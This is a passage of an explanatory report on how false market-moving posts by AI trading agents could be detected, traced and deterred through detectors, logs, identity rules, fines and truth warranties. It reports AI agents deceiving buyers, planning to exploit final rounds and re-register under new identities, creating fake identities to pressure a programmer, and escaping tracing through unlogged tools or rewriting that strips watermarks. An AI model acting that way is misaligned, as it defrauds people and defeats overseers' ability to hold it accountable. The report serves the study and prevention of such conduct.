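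Researchers outside a regulator have trouble getting even the posts. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) combines social-media and market data into a daily manipulation score for each share. The score rises with the number of posts, positive sentiment, signs of automated accounts, near-identical wording, and unusual prices or trading volumes. The prices were real, but an archive of Reddit posts had shut down in 2023, so Neela generated artificial social-media data to match published descriptions of the 2021 trading frenzies. The system flagged GameStop 22 days before its January 2021 peak, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the social-media data were artificial and the test set contained only three cases of manipulation. Its market data are also limited to public prices and volumes, so it can't show which accounts traded.

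### Detecting pump and dump from the text

Software can also screen posts by their wording. In an early attempt, *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*, Nam and Skillicorn (2023) collected 18,555 posts and 312,578 comments written between October 2019 and June 2020 on two Reddit forums about penny stocks.

The researchers had no list of proven frauds, so they labelled posts by the market movements that followed. A post counted as pump and dump if the share's price and volume both rose more than two standard deviations above their averages for the previous five days and the price then dropped. They excluded the steepest rises, which they thought more likely to reflect real news. This left 3,006 suspicious posts. They counted a comment as part of the pump if the original poster wrote it or if it contained at least two words from a list that included "buy", "moon"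 and "rocket".

Their preferred model, a neural network, classified 85 percent of posts correctly, but a program that labelled every post innocent would have scored 84 percent. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are suspicious, and recall, the share of suspicious posts that the model flags, are more informative than accuracy. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

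The labels are also doubtful. In one post that Nam and Skillicorn labelled as pump and dump, the writer asked why a healthcare share had shot up when he could find no reason for it. The model classified the post as innocent, which counted as a mistake in the scoring.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) had better labels in *PumpSense* because they studied people who announce their schemes. Organisers on Telegram tell followers when a pump will start and reveal the cryptocurrency only at that moment, so that everyone races to buy it. They read 283,017 messages sent from 2017 to 2023 in 39 Telegram groups that organise pumps, and marked 2,246 pump announcements. A second person relabelled a sample of 5,000 messages and almost always agreed.

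| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and Skillicorn, neural network | 53% | 77% | 0.62 |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, decision trees | 71% | 88% | 0.79 |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro, small language model | 89% | 78% | 0.83 |

The decision trees take about nine millionths of a second per group of messages, so they could screen whole platforms and pass suspicious messages to a slower model. Large language models were very good at identifying the asset a message concerns. GPT-4.1 named the right cryptocurrency in 96 percent of 420 announcements. A program that searched for known ticker symbols got none right, because symbols such as FOR and AT are also ordinary words.

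These scores would probably not hold for a trading agent's false statements. The phrase "minutes left" appeared in 41 percent of the announcements and 2 percent of other messages, but an agent that invents a navy contract has no reason to publish a countdown and can write in the style of an ordinary news report. Neither detector checks whether a post is true, so both are better suited to choosing posts for the joined test than to replacing it.

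### Why prosecutions are a poor guide

Few of the manipulation cases prosecuted in Taiwan from 1991 to 2010 rested on false statements. Nam and Skillicorn report that 3.39 percent were information-based and 96.61 percent were trade-based, and they attribute these figures to Huang and Cheng's 2015 study, *Stock manipulation and its effects*.

Those percentages cover only the schemes that prosecutors found and could prove. *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, a thesis on traders who push a share's final price of the day, estimates that about 300 cases in the United States and Canada go undetected or unprosecuted for each one that reaches court. Exchanges hold all the order data for that kind of manipulation. Investigators have less evidence for false statements, so they may well miss more of them, though there seems to be no comparable estimate. If trade-based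 schemes were caught at ten times the rate of information-based ones, information-based schemes could make up 3.39 percent of prosecutions but about 26 percent of all schemes.

Many schemes are also both trade-based and information-based. Aggarwal and Wu describe the SEC's case against the people behind WAMEX Holdings, whose shares rose from $1.375 to $22 between December 1999 and June 2000. A promoter allegedly traded through accounts in other people's names to raise the price, while he and two executives announced funding that the company had mostly not received. The SEC put the profits at over $24 million. A count that gives each case one label leaves out either the trades or the false statements. Huang and Cheng write that most of their Taiwanese cases involved a "pump-and-dump" trading strategy or attempts to stabilise a price, and some of those manipulators may also have spread stories.

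According to Charles River Associates' *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q4* (2026), Brian Kluger and Mehmet Saglam found that human traders with private information in laboratory markets systematically posted misleading messages, often successfully. These manipulators earned substantially more than other informed traders. Traders without private information also tried to deceive but generally didn't profit.

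### Tracing a post to an agent

The joined test identifies a trading account. To punish the account's owner for a false post, an investigator still has to show that the owner or the owner's agent published it.

The best evidence would be a joined log that also records what the agent had read. An owner could edit such a log after a complaint, but software can make this detectable. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. If the owner sends the latest code to an outside party each day, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. This protects only what was logged, and an owner who wants to cheat can publish through a tool the log doesn't cover. The company that supplies the language model may have its own record of the text, but someone who runs an open model on her own computer leaves no such record.

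Regulators could also require each agent to have a registered identity linked to a responsible owner. If brokers attached this identity to the agent's orders and platforms attached it to the agent's posts, an investigator could match orders to posts within minutes. Honest firms would presumably register, but other owners could let their agents post as ordinary people, and an agent might hide its identity without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that created several fake online identities during a cyber test and used them to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code.

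Provenance marks are a third source of evidence. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern that a detector can later recognise. However, a short post may be too short for reliable detection, and rewriting it with another model can destroy the pattern. For images, software can attach a signed record of the tool that made them, but a screenshot does not preserve it. Even an intact mark shows only where the material came from, not whether it is true.

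Tracing will therefore work better against firms that keep good records and make mistakes than against people who set out to deceive. Investigators are more likely to catch deliberate deceivers by following the profit, which has to arrive in somebody's account.

### How large the fine has to be

Suppose the false post in the 1,000-share example earns $130 and the authorities catch one such lie in five. Lying stops being profitable when

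fine > profit / probability of detection = $130 / 0.2 = $650.

With 10,000 shares and the same effect on the price, the profit is $1,300, and the fine has to exceed $6,500 to deter the lie. A fixed fine per post can't suit both cases. A fine of $1,000 has an expected cost of $200, which deters the smaller lie but leaves the larger one with an expected profit of $1,100. The agent publishes one post in either case, so under a fixed fine it does best to lie rarely and hold a large position each time.

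A fine of just over five times the profit would deter both. Confiscating only the profit would not, because the agent would keep it in four cases out of five and still expect to make $104 from the $130 lie. The required multiple grows quickly as detection gets worse. If the authorities caught only one lie in 301, as the closing-price estimate would imply, the fine for the $130 lie would have to exceed $39,000, which many retail customers couldn't pay. Even with a 20 percent chance of detection, a customer who has $5,000 to lose has no financial reason to avoid any lie that earns more than $1,000.

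Basing the fine on actual profit also creates a problem when bad news about the whole market arrives just after the false post. The agent may then lose money on its trade, even though its readers overpaid by as much as they would have without the news. A court could instead multiply the abnormal price move by the number of shares, which gives $150 for the smaller lie however the trade turned out. That requires a decent estimate of the price move, which is rarely possible for a single small lie.

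Whoever the law treats as the speaker pays the fine, probably months after the post. During training, a designer who expects a $1,000 fine in one case out of five could subtract $200 from the agent's reward for each post known to be false. After training, the agent's owner can still remove its access to the posting tool.

### Staking money on a claim

With a truth warranty, the speaker publishes a claim together with a sum of money as a stake, and anyone who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it. The speaker loses the stake if a challenge succeeds and gets it back if the claim is true. Because the speaker has put up the money in advance, nobody has to trace the author or collect a fine, so the method could work even for anonymous accounts.

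*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such warranties in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online shop. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, so a seller could pass off a low-quality product as high-quality and make $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality one. The instructions told sellers they could advertise any quality they liked.

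In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 warranty, which a buyer could challenge for $1. A seller who lied under warranty and lost the challenge lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds one-quarter.

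| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Lei and colleagues examined the sellers' plans in the ratings-only market and found that every seller intended to exploit the final rounds and that 63 percent showed interest in restarting under a new identity.

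The case for warranties is weaker than it looks from the table. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, with or without a warranty. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller could therefore have lied without staking anything and kept the $6. The sellers may not have realised this, because their instructions warned that some goods might not sell.

In further runs, sellers could message one another and received news of higher platform fees, debt or a price war. Lies in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run, fewer than in the main experiment's market with warranties, and it isn't clear why. Adding warranties reduced lies to zero under higher fees and to one under debt, but only from 10 to 8 during a price war. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only five runs per condition and all used the same, fairly old model. Lei and colleagues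 cite an earlier experiment in which warranties also reduced cheating by language-model sellers when the buyers were human.

The shop's buyers learned the truth as soon as they had paid, but a false takeover story about a share may take weeks to disprove, and somebody has to judge the challenge. The stake has to stay locked up until then, much as a holding rule has to outlast the lie. But a challenger in a share market needn't be a customer. Professional investors could search for false claims and make a living from the stakes they win. If a challenge costs $50 and a successful one wins a $500 stake, it is worth making whenever the claim is more than 10 percent likely to be false.

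Setting the size of the stake is harder. Each lie in the shop earned a known amount, but a trading agent's profit depends on a position that its readers can't see. A large stake may even help a liar by making the claim more convincing. Suppose an agent with 10,000 shares stakes $500 on its false post, and the stake makes the post so convincing that the price rises by $0.30 instead of $0.15. The agent makes $2,800 on its shares and loses the whole stake, which leaves it with $2,300, compared with the $1,300 it would have made without the warranty.

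A broker could prevent this by certifying that the stake matches the position. If one in four false claims is successfully challenged, a stake of more than $0.52 a share makes a lie that raises the price by $0.15 unprofitable, but a lie that raises it more can still make money. Honest agents would also lose money when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in twenty, an honest agent with a $520 stake loses an average of $26 per claim, out of the $40 it earns from a minor finding.

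A warranty also does nothing about selective disclosure, because an agent that publishes only true facts gets its stake back.
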